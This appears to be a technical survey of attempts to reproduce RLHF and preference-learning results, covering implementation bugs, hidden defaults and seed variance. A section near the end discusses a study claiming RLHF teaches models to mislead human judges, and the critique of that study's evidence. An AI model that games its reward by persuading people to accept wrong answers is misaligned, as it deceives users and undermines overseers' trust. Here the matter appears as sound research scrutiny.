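The reward model's accuracy had looked fine throughout. If a bright, unchanging background adds 5 to the predicted reward at every step, both clips gain the same amount, so comparing the clips can't reveal the error.

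Normalising the rewards should remove this offset, but only if the code calculates the mean and standard deviation correctly. Rahtz warns that a running variance is tricky to compute. If the estimated standard deviation were ten times too large, the policy would receive rewards a tenth of the intended size, but the reward model's accuracy would look the same.

Rahtz found the missing normalisation almost by accident. Training worked much better when he used the difference between successive frames as input, and he could not see why this mattered so much in such a simple environment. Subtracting one frame from the next turns every unchanging pixel into zero, whatever its original brightness, so the trick had masked the bug. He might never have found it if he had kept the trick without investigating why it worked.

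### A dropout fix that broke training

The reward model processes both clips in a pair with the same network. If the code randomly picks new parts of that network to drop for each clip, the clips pass through slightly different networks, so even identical clips get different totals.

During a final clean-up, Rahtz noticed that his code did this. He changed it so that both clips used the same random choice, and training failed completely. The reward model's accuracy again looked exactly the same.

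He doesn't explain why, but the mistake may have worked as extra regularisation. Suppose two clips are equally good, and dropout shifts each total at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the shifts are independent, the gap between the totals has a standard deviation of about 0.7, which raises the average loss from 0.69 to about 0.75. Training can reduce this extra loss by making the totals less sensitive to dropout, for example by making the outputs smaller.

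If similar clips share the same random choice, their totals shift together and the gap between them barely changes. The extra pressure on the outputs then disappears, and the predicted rewards can drift in ways that don't affect the comparisons but do affect the policy. This explanation is untested, but one way to check it would be to keep the corrected dropout and add the L2 penalty, which Rahtz had left out.

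He had chosen his other settings while the mistake was in place, so the correct code may have needed different ones. The 2017 appendix gives a dropout value but doesn't specify whether the two clips share a random choice, so a reader can't tell which version the original system used.

### Settings that worked once

When Rahtz thought the system was complete, he wrote tests that trained an agent on each task from start to finish. The moving-dot test kept failing. He launched three more copies of the run that had originally worked, and only one of the three succeeded.

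The likely cause is that someone who adjusts settings until a run succeeds will stop at the first success, whether the settings are good or the run was lucky, and then treat that success as evidence for the settings. Repeating each test three times would have exposed lucky runs earlier, but for Pong that meant about 480 hours of processor time and $15 per idea.

Fixing the seed would not have made these runs fully repeatable. In Rahtz's code, the policy, the comparison screen and the reward model run as separate processes. The policy discards new clips if the comparison process hasn't collected the previous one, so the timing of the processes affects which clips a person can see.

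The original system depended on timing in a similar way. Christiano and colleagues report that the reward model typically processed one comparison per ten policy steps "on our hardware". On a faster machine, the same code with the same settings could train the reward model more for each policy step.

### What the rebuilt system left out

Rahtz reached his goals without several parts of the original:

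| 2017 system | Rahtz's version |
|---|---|
| Three reward models, with clips chosen by their disagreement | One reward model, with clips chosen at random |
| Dropout, batch normalisation and an adaptive L2 penalty | Dropout only |
| Comparisons that become less frequent during training | A constant rate |
| An allowance for 10% random answers | The plain Bradley-Terry formula |

He had written code for an ensemble, but early experiments suggested that training succeeded more often with random clips. He left out the allowance for random answers because he couldn't see how to make it change the gradients, although a correct version does.

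None of these parts is necessary for Pong or for staying level with other cars. Removing them together is also more informative in one respect than removing them one at a time, because a part can look useless in an ablation if another part does the same job. Apart from dropout, nothing left in Rahtz's system did the same job as the parts he removed.

But these tasks are easy for this purpose. Ibarz and colleagues found that very little synthetic feedback was enough for Pong in every version of their system. A synthetic labeller also makes no mistakes, so allowing for mistakes could hardly have helped there. In Enduro, training the policy took only about an hour, so lowering the rate of comparisons during training had little time to affect the result.

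Rahtz also cautions that the reward model for Enduro may have succeeded by memorising examples, because his comparisons covered nearly every position the cars could take on the track. His results are therefore weak evidence on whether harder games such as Q*bert or Breakout need the missing parts.

### Details the paper leaves unclear

Readers of the 2017 paper have to guess at some settings. According to its appendix, the Atari policy was trained with the Adam optimiser and "α = 0.99". In Adam, α usually denotes the learning rate, but the appendix lists that as 0.0007. A value of 0.99 would make sense as the decay rate in RMSProp, a related optimiser, so the appendix may name the wrong optimiser.

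The appendix also lists "life loss ending an episode" among its standard changes to the games, but elsewhere says that the agent receives no signal when it loses a life. Perhaps the first description applies only to training on the true score. Ending episodes when a life is lost while training from comparisons would give the agent information about the task that the experiment was supposed to hide.

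A simpler inconsistency is that the main text first says the Atari results use 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons, which are the numbers for the robot tasks, and then discusses results with 3,300. These problems aren't serious for someone who has the original code, but each one gives someone working from the paper another version to try.

### A second system by some of the original authors

Three of the six researchers who wrote the 2018 paper by Ibarz and colleagues had also worked on the 2017 paper, so unfamiliarity with the method can't explain why the two papers' scores differ. The 2018 paper compares the two systems on six games, without demonstrations. The 2017 system trained its policy with an actor-critic algorithm, which learns a policy alongside a network that predicts future reward. The 2018 system used DQN, which predicts the future reward of each action and usually picks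 the action with the highest prediction.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 comparisons | DQN, 3,400 comparisons | Actor-critic, 5,500 comparisons | Actor-critic, 3,300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

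Results on Pong and Seaquest were nearly the same, while those on Enduro and BeamRider differed by a large margin and in opposite directions. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the differences to DQN.

There is good evidence that the choice of algorithm affected the results in Enduro and BeamRider. In Enduro, the actor-critic algorithm had struggled even with the true score. In BeamRider, a DQN-based policy trained with expert demonstrations and the true score reached only 5,170, about half of what the actor-critic algorithm had achieved from comparisons, so the learned reward can't be the only thing limiting DQN's performance in that game.

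The results on the other games are harder to interpret. Breakout scores depend heavily on whether the agent learns to tunnel through the bricks. On Q*bert, DQN did better with half as many comparisons, while the actor-critic algorithm did much worse with fewer. With so few runs, some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

The algorithm was also far from the only thing that changed:

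| Setting | 2017 system | 2018 system |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Three, averaged | One |
| Choice of clips | Disagreement between reward models | Random |
| Comparisons used for training | Latest 3,000 | All so far |
| Reward-model training | About 1 comparison per 10 policy steps | 1 comparison per policy step |
| Changes to the reward model | Continuous | Once every 100,000 policy steps |
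| Extra regularisation | None | Noise on the images and a penalty on large rewards |
| Parts of the screen reported as hidden | Score, Enduro's speedometer and BeamRider's enemy count | Score |

The 2018 system trained its reward model on about ten times as many examples per policy step, counting repeats. The extra training could have improved the learned reward or made overfitting worse. Both systems hid the end of each game from the policy.

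Enduro awards points at a rate that depends on the car's speed, so a visible speedometer would make the synthetic labeller's choices much easier to predict. Ibarz and colleagues may have hidden the speedometer without mentioning it. If it was visible, part of the rise from 0 to 1,600 could come from the reward being easier to learn. A clean test would run both policy algorithms with the same reward-model code and the same parts of the screen hidden.

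### An agent that defended half the screen

AE Studio, a software and data science consultancy, wrote a short teaching version of the system that one person can run alone. The program waits for that person to label a whole batch of clips, then trains the reward model, trains the policy, and collects new clips. Nothing trains while the person is away, so neither network can overfit to old comparisons in the meantime.

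On Cart Pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent learned to keep the pole up after one round. After a second round, it also kept the cart near the centre. The whole process took less than 30 minutes.

The Atari experiments were less successful. In Pong, the agent kept its paddle near the bottom, returned balls in the lower half of the screen, and always lost the point when the ball was in the upper half. In Donkey Kong, it moved right towards the first ladder and then got stuck. AE Studio believes more training would probably have solved both problems, but chose not to train for longer because the code was meant for teaching.

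Poor exploration could produce the same behaviour. Once the Pong paddle stays low, no clip shows it returning a high ball, so more training would only make the agent better at defending the lower half.

For Pong, short training still seems the better explanation. The paddle only has to move up, and an untrained policy often does this by chance, so early clips should have shown the paddle in both halves. The 2017 system and Rahtz's version both learned the game, and Rahtz's runs took many hours.

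Exploration is a more plausible explanation in Donkey Kong. People can reward each step to the right, but to climb a ladder the agent must stop at the ladder and then move up several times in a row. The agent becomes less likely to do this as its policy settles on moving right.

AE Studio gives no scores, numbers of comparisons or repeated runs, so its results can't show why the agent stopped at the ladder. One test would be to train the same policy algorithm on the game's own score for the same number of steps. If that agent also stopped at the ladder, the comparisons would not be the cause. Counting how often clips show an attempted climb would then help to distinguish poor exploration from short training.

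People use the word "implementation" loosely. In *deep-learning-from-human-preferences*, a smaller Enduro project, glucard trained the policy with PPO and used 290 human comparisons, about a twentieth of the original 5,500. The reward model also received the agent's actions as input, whereas the original Atari model used only images. Given these differences, a low score from this version would be almost no evidence about the 2017 method.

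### Code that other researchers can reuse

In 2020, Cody Wild and others at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley restructured Rahtz's code for use in other experiments. Their version works with any game that produces images and with many reinforcement-learning algorithms. It can also start from an already trained policy.

The Berkeley version leaves out the same parts of the 2017 system as Rahtz's version, and its documentation reports no new scores. Researchers who use it as a baseline are therefore comparing their methods with a simplified system, and a new method that beats it might not beat the full one.

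The wrapper can also return either the game's true reward or the learned one. By default, it switches to the learned reward after a set number of reward-model training steps. If that switch failed, the policy would keep training on the true reward and probably get an excellent score. The documentation describes a flag that shows which reward is active, and anyone reporting results from this code should check it.

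A newer library, *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), has much better general testing. It provides seven algorithms for learning rewards or policies from people, including the 2017 method. Automated tests cover 98% of the code, and the team reports benchmarking the implementations against previous results.

However, the paper's results table covers only four algorithms that learn from demonstrations, on five robot tasks. It has no results for learning from comparisons or for Atari games. Tests of individual functions are useful, but only training an agent from start to finish would reveal a mistake like the one in Rahtz's reward model, which ran without crashing and predicted comparisons accurately while its normalisation was wrong.

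The comparison method in the imitation library has become more of a flexible toolkit than a copy of the 2017 system. According to the library's *Preference Comparisons* page, users can train either one reward network or an ensemble. The page's example trains PPO on Pendulum, a simple control task, with 200 synthetic comparisons. This is a sensible way to check an installation, but Pendulum is much simpler than the Atari games.

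Benchmark results can also change within one library. In the 2022 paper, AIRL, an algorithm that learns a reward from demonstrations, scored about 9% on the Ant robot and 99% on HalfCheetah, on a scale where 0% is random and 100% matches the expert. In imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, which uses newer versions of the tasks, AIRL averaged 98% on Ant and 63% on HalfCheetah over ten runs.

### Recent work on robot tasks

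Researchers working on robot tasks now often rerun released code instead of writing their own. For example, *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PEBBLE as a baseline, running the code released with B-Pref, a benchmark for learning from preferences, and keeping the same network sizes, learning rate and reward-model update frequency. The methods received 100 comparisons on Walker and 1,000 on a door-opening task.

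Using shared code keeps the baseline consistent across papers and avoids accidentally weak reimplementations. But a mistake in that code could affect every paper that uses it, and agreement between their results would not rule it out.

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) reports a rerun of the unmodified official code for contrastive preference learning (CPL), which trains a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. The rerun used the original datasets and four fixed seeds on six tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The results closely matched the published ones on every task except Plate Slide.

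That is encouraging, but CPL is much easier to reproduce than the 2017 system. Its comparisons are fixed before training, so the policy doesn't influence which behaviours people compare. A small early difference between two runs therefore can't change the data they train on, as it can when the policy and reward model train together. The rerun also can't show whether someone could rebuild CPL from its written description.

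Results from online methods can still vary widely between runs of the same code. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PEBBLE trained on Sweep Into, another Meta-World task, with a random 10% of the comparisons mislabeled. Its average return was 850, with a standard deviation of 934. A spread this wide suggests that a few runs learned much of the task while others learned very little, so a single rerun could make the method look much better or worse than it is on average.

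### Five versions of the same algorithm

All these systems contain an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which people usually take from a library. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, tested whether the choice of library matters. They ran five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games with the same settings, five times per game. They trained the policies on the true score, so the results show how much can go wrong even without a reward model.

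With three of the implementations, half of all runs beat a professional human tester, compared with fewer than 15% with the other two. Hundal and colleagues suspect serious bugs in those two but did not identify them.

The three stronger implementations had similar overall results but differed significantly on nine games. One cause was the limit on episode length. Two of the libraries capped episodes at 108,000 frames, while OpenAI's original PPO code used an environment library that allowed longer episodes. When Hundal and colleagues used the same limit for every implementation, three of the nine differences disappeared. In Atlantis, the average score from OpenAI's code fell from about 2.1 million to 850,000, close to the scores from the other two.

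They also tested differences in how the libraries limit and average gradients, but neither explained the remaining gaps. Some of those gaps may be chance, since testing 56 games at the usual 5% threshold should produce about three false positives. The gap in Chopper Command is too large to be chance. Two implementations averaged more than 5,500 points, while OpenAI's code scored about 900 even with the corrected limit.

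Rahtz ran into similar hidden settings in Gym, the environment library that the 2017 system also used. Some versions of its Atari games ignore the agent's chosen action 25% of the time and repeat the previous one. By default, the games also return only every fourth frame. If someone added the usual frame skip of four, each decision would last 16 frames instead of four.

Conclusions about hyperparameter settings can also depend on which implementation of an algorithm is used. Hundal and colleagues repeated an earlier study of DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for robot control, using a different library's implementation. The earlier study had found that one network size and one reward scale were clearly best on HalfCheetah. With the new implementation, that network size tied with another, and all three reward scales performed about equally well. Only the result for batch size matched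 the earlier study.

### Sorting out the causes

The failures and differences fall into four groups, and each calls for a different check:

| Cause | Clearest example | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Rahtz's reward model received unnormalised images | Inspect the reward at each step as well as the accuracy |
| Unreported detail | An episode limit more than halved the Atlantis score | Compare the default settings of both libraries |
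| Changed component | DQN probably explains much of the change in Enduro | Train both algorithms on the true reward |
| Chance | The moving-dot settings worked in one of three reruns | Repeat the same run with several seeds |

The groups of causes can overlap. Rahtz's original dropout was a bug, but fixing it also changed the regularisation. The comparison of DQN with the actor-critic algorithm may include an unreported difference in the reward model's inputs. Chance can make any of the other causes look more or less important than it is.

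A single failure gives little reason to look for a bug, so it makes sense to repeat the run first. The next step is to train the policy on the true reward. If that also fails, the problem is in the environment or the reinforcement-learning code, and there is no point in adjusting the reward model yet.

Rahtz advises people not to write their own reinforcement-learning algorithm for these projects, because they wouldn't know which half of the system contained a mistake. But two of the five PPO libraries would have given poor results on most games, so even a popular library needs testing on the actual task before anyone adds preference comparisons.

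## What happened when people rebuilt language-model results?

Language-model systems depend on even more library code than game-playing agents do. Before training starts, software has to split text into tokens, make all the prompts in a batch equally long and determine where an answer ends. As in Rahtz's project, mistakes in these steps rarely crash the program and are easy to confuse with poorly chosen settings.

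In 2023, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the code that OpenAI released with its first language-model study, from 2019. Huang and a different team then rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 system for summarising Reddit posts. Both teams listed the details that anyone rebuilding these systems has to get right.

### Matching the 2019 learning curves

In a 2019 study, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book passages in a positive or a physically descriptive style. Huang and colleagues rewrote the system in PyTorch and JAX, two newer machine-learning libraries. On both tasks, their learning curves were nearly identical to those from OpenAI's code.

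Getting the old code to run for this comparison was difficult. It needed eight graphics processors of one particular type, a combination that only Amazon rented out. Some of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, so the team substituted similar public datasets. The matching curves are strong evidence that the new code does what the old code does, but weaker evidence about the numbers OpenAI originally published, which came from different data.

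### Two versions of Adam

The most surprising difference was in the Adam optimiser. Adam's running averages m and v both start at zero, so they are too small early in training. Both PyTorch and TensorFlow, the library OpenAI used in 2019, correct for this, but PyTorch adds the constant ε after correcting v and TensorFlow adds it before. If m̂ and v̂ are the corrected averages and t is the number of updates so far, the steps are

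PyTorch: learning rate × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

TensorFlow: learning rate × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε / √(1 − β₂ᵗ))

Here β₂, usually 0.999, controls how slowly v changes and is unrelated to the KL penalty's β. At the first update, TensorFlow's Adam behaves as if ε were 32 times as large as in PyTorch. The factor falls to 3.2 by the 100th update and 1.3 by the 1,000th.

A larger ε makes the steps smaller, especially for parameters with small gradients. The table shows the first step as a fraction of the learning rate, with ε set to 0.00001 in both libraries.

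| Gradient | First step in PyTorch | First step in TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 0.0001 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| 0.00001 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.000001 | 0.09 | 0.003 |

To test the effect on a real policy, Huang and colleagues recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code and trained on the same records with different optimisers. They then measured how much the policy had changed after two epochs.

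| Measure | OpenAI's code | PyTorch's Adam | Adam rewritten to match TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| How often PPO clipped the ratio | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Highest probability ratio for a token | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Lowest probability ratio for a token | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With the same nominal settings, PyTorch's version moved the policy about six times as far, as measured by KL divergence. Final performance was still roughly the same with the small GPT-2 model. With GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the early updates caused spikes in the KL divergence, which reached 17.5 in one seed on the positive-style task, compared with a target of 6.

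Someone who moved OpenAI's system to PyTorch without knowing this could easily conclude that the published learning rate was too high. Lowering it might help, but would slow the whole run to fix a problem that mostly affects the beginning.

### Padding, positions and hidden defaults

The code adds padding tokens to short prompts so that all prompts in a batch have the same length. GPT-2 takes a position number for each token, and OpenAI's code skips the padding when it assigns these numbers. Suppose a prompt has one real token and two padding tokens, and the answer has three tokens. The answer then gets positions 1, 2 and 3, just as it would without the padding. Code that counted the padding would assign 3, 4 and 5, and the model would give the same text different probabilities.

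Hugging Face's Transformers library makes this adjustment automatically when it generates text. Huang and colleagues had to supply the positions themselves when the training code later calculated the probabilities of that text. According to a note in their code, supplying the positions during generation as well made it collapse.

Several other defaults also had to match:

- OpenAI's code divides the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature when it calculates probabilities, as well as when it samples. Without this step, the KL divergence rose too quickly and performance got worse in an informal test.
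- The 2019 code always generates a fixed number of tokens, even after an end-of-text token. Transformers stops at that token by default. Passing a different setting with the request did not work, because the model's stored configuration overrode it.
- When the code runs on eight processors, each needs its own seed, or they will all make the same random choices. OpenAI's code does this for sampling but shuffles the data with the same seed on every processor, which Huang and colleagues think is a bug.

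Some differences between implementations hardly matter. PyTorch by default calculates variance by dividing by one less than the number of values, while TensorFlow divides by the number of values. This changes the standard deviation by 6% for nine rewards, but only by about 0.004% for 512 answers of 24 tokens each.

### What the 2023 project could not reproduce

Huang and colleagues left OpenAI's 2019 summarising tasks out of their reproduction because training was slow and brittle. One run took almost four days and cost about $3,000, at $31 an hour for the machine. The learned reward rose, but the policy did not learn to summarise by copying well-chosen sentences, the behaviour OpenAI had called "smart copier", and its outputs looked overfitted.

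The run used the machine that OpenAI's code requires, so the result probably came from rerunning the original code, not from a fault in the new version. The substitute data or an unlucky seed could explain it. At $3,000 a run, repeating the experiment enough times to find out would have been expensive.

### Rebuilding the summarising system

The 2020 Reddit summarisation task was better suited to replication, because posts and summaries are short and bad summaries are fairly easy to recognise. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes with four seeds each, and documented more than 20 implementation details. They used a learning rate of 0.000003 for the supervised model, the reward model and the policy without searching, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate rate for each.

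| Model size | Reward model's accuracy on human comparisons | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | About 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The reward models improved with size, as in OpenAI's study, and so did the policies. GPT-3.5 chose summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger policies also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

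This replicates the finding that larger models do better, though with a language model in place of human judges. The win rates are harder to interpret because the trained policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and longer summaries tended to win. The trained policies still did better when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

Controlling for length matters when judging reward whitening, which lowered the win rate but also made the summaries shorter. At equal lengths, the policies did about equally well with and without whitening.

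Some of the details fill gaps in the original paper. OpenAI trained the policy on 1 million answers, but its dataset contained only 116,722 posts. Huang and colleagues guessed that the code went through the posts about 8.6 times and reshuffled them after each pass.

Other details prevent errors that are hard to notice. For example, dropout has to be off during policy training because it would change PPO's probability ratio even when the policy hasn't changed.

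### A model that never stops

GPT-2 has no padding token, so many training scripts also use the end-of-text token for padding. Huang and colleagues warn against this.

During supervised training, each example consists of a post, a summary, an end-of-text token and then padding. The code leaves padding tokens out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to write them. If padding and end-of-text are the same token, the code also leaves out the real ending. The model is then trained on the summary but not on when to stop, so it often keeps writing.

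The mistake does more damage in the next stage. Training uses only the reward model's score at the end-of-text token, so its scores at other tokens are meaningless. For one summary, it gave −7.04 at a token in the middle, −1.83 two tokens before the end and 0.65 at the end. An answer without an end-of-text token therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give such answers a fixed reward of −1, as they believe OpenAI did.

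If the faulty supervised model has a 0.1% chance of stopping at each token, only about 5% of its answers will end within the 53-token limit. In a batch of 512, about 26 answers get a real score and the rest get −1, so the policy learns very little about what makes a good summary.

The penalty should at least teach the policy to stop, but like the full-stop rule in the 2019 code, it has the opposite effect if finished answers score below −1. Huang and colleagues print two examples in which the supervised model's finished summaries scored −3.4 and −4.0. These examples use a small policy and a larger reward model than the one used to train it, so they don't show that the penalty had this effect in training. With separate tokens for padding and end-of-text, the trained policies always learned to end their summaries.

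A researcher could not tell from the reward curve that the padding token was the problem. They would see flat rewards and long, rambling answers, and would probably try a different learning rate or a stronger KL penalty first.

### Is sensitivity to settings often just a bug?

Once the implementation details were right, one learning rate worked for three stages and three model sizes. This suggests some of the method's reputation for needing careful tuning comes from faulty code. The Adam difference supports this, since it makes the early steps larger than expected from the learning rate. A bug can also make the settings that compensate for it look essential, as Rahtz found when he corrected his dropout code and training stopped working.

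Huang and colleagues tried only one learning rate, so their experiment doesn't show that learning rates matter little. A rate twice as high might have failed. Their rate also falls in the range that most language-model experiments with learned rewards use, and those experiments had already narrowed the choice.

Two runs with the smallest model, which had 1 billion parameters, over-optimised and reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. The policy ran whole sentences together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Each model size had four seeds, so these two could be half of the runs at that size.

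The small reward model is a more likely cause of these failures than a bug. It agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than chance, and the two policies that collapsed earned more of the reward they were trained on than the other runs did. A lower learning rate, a larger β or an earlier stop might have prevented the collapse, so these settings may matter even when the code is correct.

A direct test would be to sweep the learning rate twice, once with the correct code and once with a known bug put back in. A much narrower range of workable rates with the bug would be good evidence that bugs cause sensitivity. Until someone does this, it's reasonable to check the code before a large search, but not to skip the search.

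### A failed attempt with music

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, used OpenAI's 2019 code to improve a GPT-2 model that composed folk tunes in ABC notation, a text format for music. He describes the project in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. From November 2019 to January 2020, he collected about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds of training and sampling.

He then compared tuned and untuned samples without knowing which was which. The tuned ones won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44% (his page gives 46%). If there were no difference, a result at least this far from an even split would occur about one time in ten. The test rules out a large improvement but doesn't show that training made the music worse. Branwen thought the tuned model repeated itself less, and repetition was one of the faults he had hoped to fix.

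OpenAI's full-stop rule caused an early problem. Most tunes in ABC notation contain no full stops, so every sample got a reward of −1 and the policy had nothing to learn from. Branwen hadn't noticed the problem in the poetry model he had also been training. He found the cause only when he reread OpenAI's paper, and then removed the rule.

He also had to change many settings, partly because he had two consumer graphics cards instead of OpenAI's eight much more powerful processors.

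| Setting | OpenAI's code | Branwen's version |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 24 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Policy batch size | 512 | 18 |
| Policy learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Reward-model batch size | 32 | 10 |
| Starting β | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Target KL divergence | 6 | 25 |

Branwen lowered β and raised the KL target because the original penalty seemed to stop the policy from exploring. His target was about four times OpenAI's, but it still left the policy less room to change each token, because KL divergence adds up over all the tokens in an answer. OpenAI's target allowed 0.25 per token over 24 tokens, while Branwen's allowed about 0.10 per token over 256.

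The small batches would also have made each update noisier, because averaging over 18 answers instead of 512 makes the random error in the gradient about five times as large. The lower learning rate compensates for some of this noise.

Branwen suggests three explanations for the result: too few ratings, bad hyperparameters, and comparing samples that did not share an opening. He favours the first, because some of OpenAI's 2019 tasks needed up to 60,000 ratings. His reward model was also inaccurate, and the policy kept finding repetitive patterns that it scored highly. He built up a long blacklist of these patterns so that his rating script could automatically mark them as losers.

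More ratings would probably have helped, but OpenAI's descriptive-writing task needed only about 5,000, so 7,400 is not obviously too few. Judging a tune is harder than judging whether a passage is descriptive, and the answers were ten times as long. But so many settings changed at once that we can't tell from the experiment whether the problem was too few ratings or a bad configuration.

Branwen concluded more broadly that the method wastes data. He proposed removing the policy and using the reward model's gradients to improve a piece of text directly. Training a policy worked well in later RLHF research, though with much larger models and far more comparisons than he had.

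### Did training teach models to mislead people?

A rebuild can also reproduce a published result and still cast doubt on what it means. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reported that a standard RLHF pipeline made language models better at convincing people but not more often correct. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The paper reported that they accepted wrong answers more often after the models were trained, by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long stories and 18.3 points on programming problems.

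Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this work. Instead they published a critique, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), which later appeared as a blog post at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They reran the original code on the story questions and reproduced the published pattern, in which the learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

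But the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions. Even the supervised model that Wen and colleagues had released answered B 88.5% of the time. Chandna and colleagues then looked through the code and found several problems:

- The code cut each story to 482 tokens before showing it to the policy, although the Llama 2 model could read 4,096. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question.
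- The reward model saw the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.
- In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense programs that are hard for people to check.

Because of the first problem, the policy had almost no room to improve honestly. If 14% of the questions are answerable, a policy that answers all of those correctly and guesses on the rest would get only 57% right. The original policy started at about 52%, so training could have added at most five points of accuracy, while the policy could always earn more reward by arguing more persuasively.

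Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments, the one that used the story questions and a general-purpose reward model. They gave the full story to both networks, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy explain its reasoning before answering.

| Version | Model | Story | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2 | Cut for the policy, hidden from the reward model | About 52% | About 50% |
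| Changed | Llama 3.1 | Full story for both | 49% | 72% |
| Changed, with the faults put back | Llama 3.1 | Cut for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Not stated | Close to 50% |

With the full story, the learned reward and accuracy rose together. This is strong evidence that the missing text kept the original policy from learning to answer correctly.

The last row is harder to interpret because Chandna and colleagues no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as a rising learned reward with falling accuracy, even with the faults put back. The faults alone therefore can't explain the original pattern, although the summary of their critique says they do. The new model or the new prompt must also have made a difference.

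The test was also weak because a policy that starts near 50% accuracy on two-answer questions can't easily get much worse. If training made the policy's arguments more convincing while its accuracy stayed near chance, the result would still fit the original claim but would not count as reward hacking under this definition.

Changing the model also meant retuning the learning rate, its schedule and the KL penalty by hand. Each run took about three days on eight A100 graphics processors, so it was impractical for Chandna and colleagues to test each change separately. They acknowledge that their evidence is partial because they didn't repeat the human study, the programming experiment or the experiment with a reward model trained specifically for the story questions. They also accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and question only whether this experiment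 shows it happening in an ordinary pipeline.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had set the limits deliberately. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that judges in earlier research on AI debate hadn't seen the full text. They added that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on full documents. Chandna and colleagues answered that the earlier judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper never mentions these limits.

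The reply is more convincing as a defense of withholding the story from the reward model than from the policy. Human raters often judge answers without reading all the sources, and a reward model without the story is a crude version of that. But a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the document. The original experiment still shows what can happen when neither network has the information it needs, but it is poor evidence about systems in which the policy can find the right answer. Repeating the human study with full stories would be the most useful next test.

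## When is a reported improvement only a difference in tuning or luck?

Rahtz's moving-dot settings worked in one of three reruns. Three runs are far too few to tell how often those settings succeed, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. If the true rate is one in three, there is a 30% chance that all three runs fail, and a researcher could easily discard settings that work.

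Comparing two methods is harder still. Suppose one method succeeds in all three of its runs and another fails in all three. Even if the methods are equally good, three successes and three failures will split this cleanly between them one time in ten.

Current advice on this problem goes back to two papers on ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm on HalfCheetah ten times with the same settings and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends reporting confidence intervals instead of single averages, and using the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

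### How many seeds does a comparison need?

The usual formula for the number of seeds per method is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation between seeds and d is the true gain. With this many seeds, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% threshold. *What Broke & Why* reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between its own runs. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 seeds, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes about 99. The guide warns that s must come from independent training runs. Variation between the checkpoints of one run, or between test prompts, answers a different question.

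The spread between seeds varies widely from one experiment to another, so a researcher can't rely on the spread reported in another paper. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, much smaller than the 3.9 to 4.6 points its method gained over ordinary DPO. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI coding agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter language model, most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9. By the formula, detecting a 1-point gain takes 4 seeds per method when s is 0.5 and about 750 when s is 6.9.

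*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured variation due to luck by rerunning one training recipe with new seeds and keeping everything else the same, including the test questions. The results varied about twice as much as suggested by the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds and found a variance of 18.2 (a standard deviation of about 4.3 points) on the least stable task. No seed was consistently best, including 42, which some researchers believe is lucky.

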